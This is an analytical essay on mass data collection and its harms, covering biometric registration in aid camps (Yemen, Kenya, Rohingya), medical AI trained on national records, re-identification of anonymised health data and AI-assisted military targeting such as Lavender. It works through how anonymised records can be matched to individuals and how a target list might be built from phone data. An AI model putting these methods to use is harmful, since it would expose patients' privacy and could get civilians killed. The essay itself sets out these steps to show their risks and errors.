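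Aid agencies have published much less about their error rates than UIDAI has, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular camp needs to collect ten fingerprints and two iris scans from each person or could manage with less.

### How much fraud biometrics removes

Agencies often measure success by how much a list shrinks. The Pathways Commission (2019), citing the World Bank, notes that biometric audits cut Nigeria's pension roll by 40%. In Uganda, UNHCR and the government re-registered refugees biometrically in 2018, and the official total fell from about 1.4 million to 1.1 million.

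These numbers do not show how much of the fall was due to biometrics. Any audit that makes people appear in person will remove from the list the dead, those who have moved away and names that officials invented, even if nobody takes a fingerprint. It will also remove people entitled to aid who were ill or never heard about the audit. A fair test would be to count people in person first and then report how many more duplicates the scans found.

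UIDAI estimated in 2012 that about 0.5% of enrolments were duplicates, so it had to scan about 200 people to find one duplicate. Some apparent duplicates were not attempts at fraud. Nadhamuni mentions enrolment staff who used their own biometrics to help residents enrol. The duplicate rate could well be higher among refugees, because a second registration may bring a second ration.

The strongest evidence about checks at the point of collection comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. Households in some areas but not others had to confirm their identity biometrically to buy subsidised food. The requirement alone did not reduce the amount of food that went missing, but it cut benefits by about a tenth for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. When the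 government later used the scan records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, losses fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that households received.

One explanation is that a shopkeeper can cheat a family without anyone using a false identity. If the family is entitled to 25 kilograms of rice and the shopkeeper hands over 22, a fingerprint check confirms who the family is but not how much rice it received. A biometric check can stop theft that depends on a false identity, so an agency needs to know how its food is disappearing before deciding that it needs fingerprints.

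### The dispute in Yemen

WFP faced this problem in Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls the capital, Sanaa, and much of the north. In December 2018, it discovered that food was being systematically diverted in Houthi areas through a local partner linked to the authorities (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019, *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve*). Deduplication would not have caught this, because a partner can sell food from a warehouse without anyone registering twice. Checking fingerprints at each distribution would have been more useful, since the partner could not have recorded deliveries to people who never came. But officials could still have taken the food from people afterwards or influenced who got onto the list.

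The World Food Programme (WFP) pressed for biometric registration in Yemen, and in April 2019 Houthi leaders asked it to stop. They said WFP's control of the data broke Yemeni law, and they wanted a Yemeni welfare agency to run the process. They also pointed out that WFP received money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against them. They say they offered to give recipients cards and to replace food with cash. According to Biometric Update, WFP was unwilling to hand out cash without iris scans and ten fingerprints because of the risk of corruption.

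Both sides had good reasons for distrust. The Houthis could have used such a database to find individuals in territory they controlled, and they feared their enemies might do the same. The people being asked for their fingerprints had little say in the dispute.

In June 2019, WFP stopped general food aid to 850,000 people in Sanaa (WFP, *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*), but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. WFP and the Houthis reached an agreement in August. WFP planned to register 9 million people in Houthi areas, but food deliveries would resume before registration began, according to Citizen Digital's *WFP to resume food aid to Yemenis in Houthi-controlled area*.

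Registration made little progress. An internal audit by WFP (2022) found that the agency had biometrically registered only 2.3 million of an estimated 13 million recipients, nearly all in the south. A pilot in the north had covered about 60,000 people, and the authorities there had not approved its expansion. In December 2021, the internationally recognised government in the south also told local officials not to permit biometric registration.

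Even so, WFP helped 15.5 million people in 2021, using spreadsheets and other manual lists for most of them. It made 272,000 phone calls to check whether recipients were getting their aid. The auditors concluded that these checks could not fully assure WFP that the right people received the right amount. That uncertainty matters, but WFP evidently could feed millions of people without their fingerprints, so the registration it had demanded in 2019 was not strictly necessary for delivering food.

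Disagreements over lists of recipients continued. At the end of 2023 WFP paused general food aid in the north because funding was short and talks about registering and prioritising households were unfinished, and emergency food aid did not resume for eight months, according to a later WFP audit (2025). The Houthis detained seven WFP staff in January 2025, and one WFP staff member died in detention the next month. WFP suspended its work in the north that August and began closing it permanently in January 2026, according to Hallam's *Yemen* (2026). The closure followed the crackdown on aid workers, and the biometrics dispute was at most part of the background.

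### Kenyan citizens in a refugee database

During droughts in the 1990s and later, some Kenyan families of Somali ethnicity registered as refugees at nearby camps because the camps had food. Many of the people they registered were children. UNHCR ran the registration for Kenya's government for most of this period and began storing fingerprint images in 2007.

Kenyans must apply for a national identity card when they turn 18. The authorities compare each applicant's fingerprints and personal details with the list of refugees, and reject anyone who appears on it. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives an estimate of 40,000 people affected. Without a card, they could not open a bank account, work legally or register a marriage. One man finished a degree-level course but could not graduate because the university required a national identity card to rent a gown.

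The fingerprint system may have worked perfectly in all these cases, since each applicant was the child who had registered in the camp years earlier. The mistake was to infer from the match that the applicant was not Kenyan. Better scanners would have made things worse by flagging people whom a weaker system would have missed. Human Rights Watch found no procedure for people to request the removal of their records from the refugee database.

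The government set up committees to examine individual cases. They had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and between 4,500 and 5,000 in Wajir County, according to the petition in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (High Court of Kenya, 2025). Many of those cleared stayed in the database anyway. One petitioner was eight when his uncle registered him. He received a clearance letter in 2020 but still had no identity card when the case began a year later.

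The government argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune by pretending to be refugees. The judge replied that people had done so out of desperation, and that citizens by birth do not lose their citizenship by registering as refugees. In January 2025 the court gave the authorities 60 days to take everyone already cleared off the refugee database, and six months to start examining the rest. It refused to declare people citizens before a committee had checked them. It also rejected the claim that UNHCR had violated the petitioners' rights by giving their data to the government, because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach.

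### Rohingya data and the freedom to refuse

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, have fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018, UNHCR and Bangladesh began jointly registering them, recording fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food and medical care.

Bangladesh then sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that the lists sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including thumbprint images. The refugees had fled Myanmar's government, and in February 2021 its army took full power. Myanmar had by then cleared about 42,000 people to return. Bangladesh announced in April 2025 that the number had risen to 180,000, and that Myanmar was still checking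 the photographs and names of another 70,000.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said staff had told them to register to get aid, and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of them later found a box on his receipt that recorded his consent, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee whom staff had asked said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

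UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had asked a separate question about Myanmar, that people who refused still received the card, and that the vast majority had agreed. It accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees, and that it had carried out several risk assessments but not the full data protection assessment its policy requires. It said the purpose was to protect the refugees' right to go home, since most had no papers proving they came from Myanmar.

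Human Rights Watch's sample is small and included 21 people whom Myanmar had cleared for return, so it cannot show how common these experiences were. UNHCR could have strengthened its case by stating how many people had refused. Refugees had protested against the registration in 2018, partly because they feared forced return, so a noticeable number should have refused if the question was clear and refusing was safe.

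All 21 of those cleared hid in other camps because they were afraid, which is a harm from the data sharing even if no one is ever forced to return. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by the time of the report, and UNHCR said it had found no harm from the sharing.

The writer Zara Rahman had predicted much of this in 2017. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, she recalls warning that refugees might believe their aid depended on giving biometrics, and that the data would be almost impossible to get rid of. Whether the rules allow people to refuse matters little if they believe they will go hungry for refusing.

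An agency could make refusal safer by offering another way to register, such as an interview and a witness from the same village. UIDAI already needed something similar for people without usable biometrics. But anyone who wants to register twice will choose the option without a scan, so the agency has to either accept some duplicates or find other ways to check people who refuse the scan. If those checks are too burdensome, people can't realistically refuse.

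### Keeping the biometric on a card

In August 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a biometrics policy that avoids a central database for distributing aid. An ICRC worker scans a person's fingerprint and stores the template on a card, which the person keeps. At the next distribution, a device compares the person's finger with the template on the card. The ICRC keeps no copy, and a person who changes their mind can return or destroy the card.

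The ICRC's policy does not generally treat consent as a sufficient legal basis for collecting biometrics, because people in an emergency may have no real choice. The ICRC relies instead on its humanitarian mandate, and has to justify each use of biometrics in advance. It also promises to respect the wishes of people who don't want to provide them.

The card catches an impostor who has stolen or bought it, because the fingerprints will not match. If the device also records each aid collection on the card, it will catch someone who tries to use the same card twice in one day. But it cannot catch a person who registers under two names and receives two cards, because there is no database of fingerprints to search. Similarly, when someone reports a lost card, the ICRC cannot use biometrics to tell whether they need a replacement or want a second ration. The fingerprint check may also wrongly reject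 a labourer with worn fingertips.

An agency using such a design would have had no fingerprints to give to Kenya's registration office or to Myanmar. It would still have had a list of names, which can itself be dangerous. In January 2022 the ICRC, which takes data protection seriously, disclosed that hackers had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 people, mostly from its work reuniting separated families.

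Whether the card is good enough depends on how many people register twice. At India's duplicate rate of 0.5%, a programme for 200,000 people would issue about 1,000 extra cards and lose about 0.5% of its food. Many agencies would probably accept that loss to avoid holding 200,000 sets of fingerprints. If one registration in five were a duplicate, the excess rations could feed tens of thousands of people, and the case for deduplication would be much stronger. An agency can estimate the rate by investigating a random sample of households before it scans everyone.

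Researchers working with the ICRC have also designed Janus, a system that checks for duplicate registrations without revealing the stored biometrics to the agency. Staff learn only whether a newcomer is already registered. This would make it harder for a government to obtain usable fingerprints, but the agency would still have to scan everyone, and an honest newcomer could still be denied a ration because of a false match.

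## Medical AI and the records of whole populations

Hospitals usually record facts about patients to treat them, whereas aid agencies scan refugees mainly to control who gets food. The same medical records can later train a model that helps other patients, but medical models make more mistakes about people who rarely appear in the records. Hussein Ibrahim and colleagues described this problem in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 and called it health data poverty, meaning that a person or group cannot benefit from a discovery or innovation because too few data represent them.

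*An introduction to digital determinants of health* points out that medical datasets mostly describe the people who use health services most. Someone who sees a doctor once in ten years may have diabetes that isn't in her records. A model trained on such records has few examples of people like her, and her example is mislabeled.

Developers who want a medical model to work for everybody tend to ask for the whole population's records, because smaller samples can underrepresent some groups or miss them entirely. UK Biobank, a research collection of health data, invited about 9 million people to join between 2006 and 2010, and only 5.5% did. Those who joined were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the population as a whole. Even a perfectly random sample would contain few people with rare conditions. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a random sample of a million people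 will include about ten patients, and probably none from an ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population. The records of all 57 million people in England would include about 570 patients, about 11 of them from that group.

### Genetic risk scores

A genetic risk score estimates how likely someone is to develop a disease from many small differences in their DNA. Researchers compare the genomes of people with and without the disease and give each genetic variant a weight. A person's score is

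score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each w is that variant's weight.

Most of the variants in a score are only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that causes the disease. If 90% of Europeans with a certain marker also carry the harmful variant, but only 30% of West Africans with the marker do, a weight learned from Europeans will exaggerate the marker's importance for West Africans. Adding more Europeans to the training set would make the weight more precise but would not correct this error.

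In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues tested how well scores built from European data predicted 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements. According to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, the scores were 4.9 times less accurate for people of African ancestry and 2.5 times less accurate for people of East Asian ancestry. A score that explained 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans would explain about 2% among people of African ancestry. As of February 2023, 95.2% of participants in the studies that supply the scores' weights were European.

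The largest recent effort narrowed the gap for only some groups. In 2025, Roelof Smit and colleagues published a genetic score for body mass index based on up to 5.1 million people, 71% of them of European ancestry and about 5% of African ancestry. The score explained 17.6% of the variation in body mass index among Europeans in UK Biobank and 16% among East Asian Americans, but only 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Diet and work in rural Uganda differ greatly from those in Britain, so part of this gap would probably remain no matter how many African genomes researchers collected elsewhere.

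All of Us, an American government programme, recruits volunteers from groups that earlier research neglected. By early 2024 it had released about 245,000 complete genomes, 77% of them from such groups, and found some 275 million previously unreported variants. Kristin Tsuo and colleagues (2024) used these genomes to build scores for 32 traits and diseases, and found that the added diversity improved accuracy for some traits, especially for under-represented people.

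Adding more data to the All of Us genomes sometimes made the scores worse. Tsuo and colleagues built a score for the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. In people of African ancestry, it explained 5.5% of the variation when built from All of Us alone, but 3.5% when they added UK Biobank's half a million mostly white participants. Many people of African descent carry a variant that harmlessly lowers the neutrophil count and is almost absent in Europeans, so adding the British data reduced the variant's weight in the score.

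Diverse data can also correct how doctors read a score. Average scores differ between ancestry groups for reasons unrelated to disease, so a single cut-off would label too many people in some groups as high-risk. *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* describes how an American hospital network that prepared scores for 25,000 patients adjusted for this using the genomes of 13,475 All of Us participants. The adjustment prevents these false alarms but cannot make a weak score more informative. The network started with 23 conditions and kept ten, partly based on the evidence for African and Hispanic patients.

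All of Us participants gave consent, but their genomes also reveal information about parents, siblings and children who did not. In 2023, hackers broke into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. They used a feature that connects relatives to reach data on 6.9 million people, and they advertised a list of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry. A group that contributes more genomes takes on more of this risk.

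### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger and comparing how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment makes the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen, as *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on pigs. The device can therefore give a reassuring reading when a dark-skinned patient is short of oxygen. Hospitals feed these readings into models, though the oximeter itself is not an AI system.

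During the Covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service (NHS) gave oximeters to patients at home and told them to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of those oximeter models on 903 intensive-care patients. Nurses and doctors put two oximeters on a patient's hand just before taking a routine blood sample, which gave the true oxygen level. The researchers measured skin tone with a light meter instead of using recorded ethnicity.

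On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. When the true level was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin were above 94%, depending on the device model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False positives were less common on dark skin.

A shift of 1.5 points can have such a large effect because many readings are close to the threshold. Suppose that readings for light-skinned patients with low oxygen average 93%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 16% will be above 94.5% and appear on the screen as 95% or more. If the average is 1.5 points higher for dark-skinned patients, half of their readings will appear as 95% or more.

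The patients in this study were on ventilators, and pulse oximeter readings may differ in people well enough to stay at home. In a San Francisco intensive-care unit, readings were often too low, but less so on darker skin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025). Devices like these would give light-skinned patients a margin of safety that dark-skinned patients lack.

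Finding the faulty oximeters does not require anybody's medical history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to recommend testing an oximeter on at least ten people, including two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed testing on at least 150 healthy adults who give informed consent. At least a quarter would come from each of three bands of skin tone, and each person would provide about 20 pairs of readings, for a total of 3,000. A laboratory lowers the volunteers' oxygen saturation to as little as 70% while checking their arterial blood. This is physically unpleasant, but it intrudes on the privacy of very few people, and everyone who later uses the device benefits.

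The number of volunteers affects how reliable an oximeter test is. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 people. Eleven read higher on darker skin, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers took part. A manufacturer using a small panel could therefore get a device through by luck, or by repeating the test until the device passed.

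Progress has been slow. Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the summaries of oximeters cleared since the FDA's 2013 recommendation mention testing on diverse skin tones. The new guidance is still a draft, and the FDA lists finishing it as only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

Meanwhile, the error is entering medical records. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found that scoring sleep studies by oxygen level picked up about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in white ones (Healthcare in Europe, *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). A model trained to diagnose sleep apnoea from such scores would learn to miss the same interruptions. A better sensor, tested on 150 people, might correct this, but adding the records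 of a million more Black patients would not.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight is the clearest example of a developer asking for everybody's records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on the records of about 57 million people in England. It works like a language model, but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. If a history contains chest pain, a prescription for blood pressure tablets and a hospital admission, the model estimates the chance that a heart attack or a new diagnosis will follow.

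The training data contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. That is about 175 events per person. NHS England, which runs the health service, had removed names and other direct identifiers. Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, argued that a model can benefit all patients only if it is trained on data from all kinds of patients, and that national data include minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*).

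This argument is strongest for rare diseases, because no smaller dataset would contain enough patients. It is weaker for large minorities. England has millions of residents of South Asian descent, so a sample of a few million people would include hundreds of thousands of them. The developers describe the data as broad but shallow, without doctors' notes, blood tests or scans. Chen and colleagues studied intensive-care patients and judged that, for some groups, fuller histories would help more than additional patients. A national dataset includes people who avoid doctors, but it contains little information about them.

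In June 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that NHS England was training an AI model on patient data that family doctors had provided for Covid-19 research. The committee had not known about this use, and it asked NHS England to stop processing the data and report itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

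According to the Dutch magazine ICT&health, the researchers had limited Foresight to questions about Covid-19 and therefore believed that data protection exemptions from the pandemic covered it. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show it had followed its own rules for approving the work. The group argued that a one-line entry in a public register from 2020 could not describe a project that began in 2023. The regulator later withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

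NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused. Nobody has reported a leak. The doctors complained that NHS England had used patients' information for a different purpose from the one they gave it for, which can damage trust even if the data stay secure. A public announcement in 2023, with a chance to object, would have been much less disruptive than halting the project.

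### Why records without names can still identify people

In the 1990s, Massachusetts released the hospital records of state employees with their names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find Governor William Weld's record. Six people on the list shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal area.

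Medical records are easy to match in this way because they contain so many facts. If N people are in a dataset and the facts are independent, then

other people who match ≈ N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the share of people for whom a given fact is true. Suppose that hospitals in England admit 45,000 of 57 million people on any given day, and that a newspaper has reported two dates on which a politician went into hospital. About 35 other people would share both dates. Only about 0.2 of them, on average, would also share the politician's sex and year of birth. The real number would be higher, because people who go into hospital once are more likely to go again, but a third date would usually settle the matter. Anyone who found the record could then read the rest of it.

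British and EU law treat records as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in them, so removing names is not enough. Replacing exact dates with months or years makes it harder to match records to people, but it also hides how quickly one event followed another, which a model like Foresight needs to learn.

In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that data on its 500,000 volunteers was for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had supplied the data to three academic institutions. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank suspended access to its research platform and tightened its controls, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The chair of UK Biobank's oversight committee called the listings a serious breach of contract, but said that researchers receive no directly or indirectly identifiable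 information (UK Biobank (2026)).

That is hard to reconcile with what a minister told Parliament. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reported that the data could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. About 600 volunteers share each combination of sex and month and year of birth. Suppose a colleague knows that a woman took part, when she was born, and that she smokes, eats no meat and works nights. If one volunteer in ten smokes, one in thirty eats no meat and one in ten works nights, the colleague could probably pick out her record.

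A secure research environment is meant to prevent this kind of copying. Researchers log in to a protected system to run their analysis and can take out only results that staff have checked. Foresight's researchers worked in such an environment, and the trained model had to stay there too. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

These controls make it much harder to copy or sell records. They do not stop an approved researcher from recognising a neighbour, or the organisation in charge from approving a use that patients never expected. Keeping the model inside also limits its value, because doctors cannot consult it during appointments. If NHS England let doctors use it, outsiders might be able to extract details the model had memorised, especially about people with rare diseases.

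### Misuse and repair

In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people of about 650 who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. Members understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins.

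Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university. The Havasupai sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. By then the tribe had banned the university's researchers from its land. Misusing data about a small group can therefore leave later researchers with even less data about it.

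The Royal Free hospital trust in London made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. In 2015 it gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of sudden kidney damage. The app used a standard NHS formula, not AI. In 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law because it had not properly informed patients, who would not have expected this use. The ICO did not fine the trust but required it to assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued on behalf of everyone affected, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024.

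For its next kidney model, DeepMind used records without names from about 700,000 American military veterans, 94% of them men. Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt this model in 2022 and found that it performed worse for women. They then updated it with records from a hospital that treated similar numbers of women and men. This largely closed the gap at that hospital but not among veterans, so the shortage of women was only part of the problem.

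Some communities now keep control of data about themselves. Under an arrangement that the Canadian researchers Laura Arbour and Doris Cook called "DNA on loan", a community lends samples to scientists, who must get its permission for each new purpose and return the samples on request. The Havasupai could have used such an agreement to block the migration study. The Native BioData Consortium, which Indigenous scientists founded in 2018, stores samples on tribal land in South Dakota.

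One member's DNA reveals something about the others, so requiring the community's consent gives a small group power that individual consent forms do not. But a community's leaders may refuse research that some members want, or approve research that others oppose. A community also cannot easily withdraw its data from a model already trained on them, so it would have to insist in advance that the developer retrain the model without its records if it withdrew.

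### Who opts out

In 2021, the English health service announced a plan to pool family doctors' records for research and planning. More than a million people opted out, and the service put the plan on hold (ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out*). Roughly one patient in twenty in England now has a national opt-out.

The share of patients whose records are included depends heavily on whether they must opt in or opt out. In 2023, Yvonne de Man and colleagues reviewed studies of consent to the reuse of medical records. In the one study that tried both procedures, 21% of patients agreed when they had to opt in, while 95.6% stayed in when they had to opt out. People with more education and higher incomes were more likely to consent, so an opt-in dataset tends to under-represent poorer patients. An earlier review by Michelle Kho and colleagues (2009) also found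 differences by age, sex, race, income and health, but their direction was inconsistent.

There is little direct evidence on whether opting out makes a model less accurate for the groups that do it most, but the learning curve gives a rough estimate. Suppose the part of a group's error that more data could remove is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members in the training set. That part then rises by about 2.6% if 5% of the group opts out, and by 41% if half does. In the earlier example of a minority with 1,000 members in the training set, losing half of them would raise total error from 0.132 to 0.145. Ceccon and colleagues found even smaller effects in most of their experiments when they removed most of a disadvantaged group.

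Opt-outs at the English rate are therefore unlikely to do much damage unless they are concentrated in a small group or among people with a rare disease. They may harm testing more than training, because an organisation cannot easily check how well its model works for people whose records it does not have. It could pay a few hundred volunteers from that group to share their records for a test, and respect everyone else's choice to opt out.

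A single record has hardly any effect on a model trained on millions, so one person who opts out loses almost nothing. That makes objections easy to honour, but people who object can also benefit from the data of those who do not.

### Why medicine differs from policing

Training police software on more faces from a minority makes it better at recognising members of that minority, which some of them may not want. Most patients, by contrast, want a doctor to recognise their disease. They also often return to the health service that holds their data, so they have a fair chance of benefiting from a better model themselves.

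Withholding a medical model can also do harm. Suppose that doctors working alone find 60% of cases of a cancer in every group, and that with a model's help they find 90% in the majority and 75% in a minority. Using the model creates an error gap of 15 percentage points, but doctors find 150 more cases among every 1,000 minority patients with the cancer. A hospital that refused to use the model until it worked equally well for everyone would miss those cases.

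The argument fails if the model makes care worse for the minority. A patient with Covid-19 who feels breathless might call an ambulance if she has no oximeter, but stay at home if the device shows 95%. The hospital therefore has to compare the model's results for each group with the results of the care that group would otherwise get, not just with the model's results for other groups. A test on consenting patients will often be enough for that, as it is for oximeters.

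Patients also benefit only while their records stay within medicine. From 2017, a formal agreement governed how the English health service gave patients' addresses to immigration officials trying to trace people. The government restricted the practice in 2018 after doctors and members of Parliament objected. A migrant who expects a hospital visit to lead to deportation may stay away, and then the hospital cannot treat her or learn from her case.

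## Military targeting and the surveillance of civilians

Patients often benefit from the records a hospital keeps about them, but civilians in a war zone have less reason to expect a benefit from an army that records their phone calls. Yet the law of war requires the army to check that people are not civilians before it attacks them, which gives it a reason to collect data about everybody. A false positive is a civilian whom the army labels a fighter, and the mistake can kill that person and their family.

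### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the ICRC considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds every state.

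IIHL (2021) lists seven precautions under Article 57, including verification and the choice of weapon. An army that has correctly identified a fighter must therefore still try to spare nearby civilians.

The treaty does not define "feasible", a word that, as Queguiner points out, limits what the precautions demand. Britain and several other states declared when they joined that it means whatever is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A soldier under fire from a window has seconds to decide, while a team planning to bomb a house next week can watch it for days. The law therefore expects much more checking from the planners.

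Lawyers disagree about whether a military force must gather more information or only use what it has. Britain declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which suggests that a court should not blame them for facts they lacked. But in 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the available technical means to identify targets. On this view, a commander who leaves a drone on the ground when it could have checked a house has failed in this duty.

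The two positions are compatible if one judges a particular attack by the information available and the army by how it arranged to gather information. Neither position requires an army to record a whole population's calls. An army that cannot verify a target can also comply by not attacking it.

### From phone records to a list of targets

Suppose an army is fighting in a territory of a million people and knows the names of 2,000 members of an armed group. It could build a target-recommendation system as follows:

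1. Engineers collect data on every resident, such as whom they call, where their phone goes, which chat groups they belong to and how often they change numbers.
2. They mark the 2,000 known members as examples. Everyone else stays unmarked, because the army does not know which of them are civilians.
3. They train a model to find patterns that are common among the 2,000 and rare among the rest, and it gives each resident a score from 1 to 100.
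4. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone with a higher score goes on a list of possible targets.

Engineers call this positive-unlabelled learning. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described such a tool in a February 2023 presentation and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021.

The model in step 3 really estimates how likely a person is to be on the list of known members. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to convert this into the chance that the person is a member at all:

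chance of being a member = chance of being a known member / c

where c is the share of all members whom the army already knows. Suppose 100 residents have the same pattern of calls and movements, and 10 of them are known members. If the group has 10,000 members, c is 0.2 and the chance that any one of the 100 belongs to it is 50%. If the group has only 5,000 members, c is 0.4 and the chance is 25%. The army's guess about the size of its enemy can therefore double everybody's apparent likelihood of being a fighter.

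The formula also assumes that the known members are typical of all members. If the army learned about most of them by intercepting calls, the model will be good at finding people who use the phone a lot. It may give a low score to a commander who sends messages by courier and a high score to a cousin of his who makes many calls.

War can also change what a person's behavior indicates. In a 2021 book about a similar "target machine", Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, described signs of suspicion that include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Most of Gaza's residents had to leave their homes in the first months of the war, so a change of address no longer distinguished suspects from other residents.

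### When most people on the list are civilians

Suppose that 1% of the territory's 1,000,000 residents are fighters, and that the model flags 90% of the fighters (its sensitivity) and 1% of the civilians (its false positive rate). It will flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. More than half the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies 98.9% of residents correctly.

The reason is that fighters are so rare. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and π the share of the population who are fighters, then

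share of flagged people who are fighters = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Here, 48% of the people the model flags are fighters. If 10% of the population were fighters, 91% of the people the same model flagged would be fighters.

Officers can shorten the list of civilians by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more fighters. With invented but plausible error rates, the choice might look like this:

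| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |

To flag 9,000 fighters and only 1,000 civilians, the army would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1% without losing sensitivity. Its existing records may not allow that. An electrician who works for a fighter's family calls the same numbers and visits the same buildings as the fighter. To tell them apart, the army might start recording conversations. It would have to record the whole population, including 99 civilians for every fighter, because it cannot know in advance which civilians will resemble fighters.

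The army could instead gather the finer data only on the 18,900 people already flagged. If analysts then cleared 95% of the civilians and 5% of the fighters, 8,550 fighters and 495 civilians would remain flagged. The analysts would need new evidence for this, just as detectives do after a face match. If they spent an hour on each person, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day would take 19 days.

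### The evidence about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, two linked Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the officers' account, the system gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

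The officers also said that little checking followed. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one of them estimated spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. At that speed, the hundred analysts in the example would finish in about an hour, and they would remove the women from the list but no civilian men.

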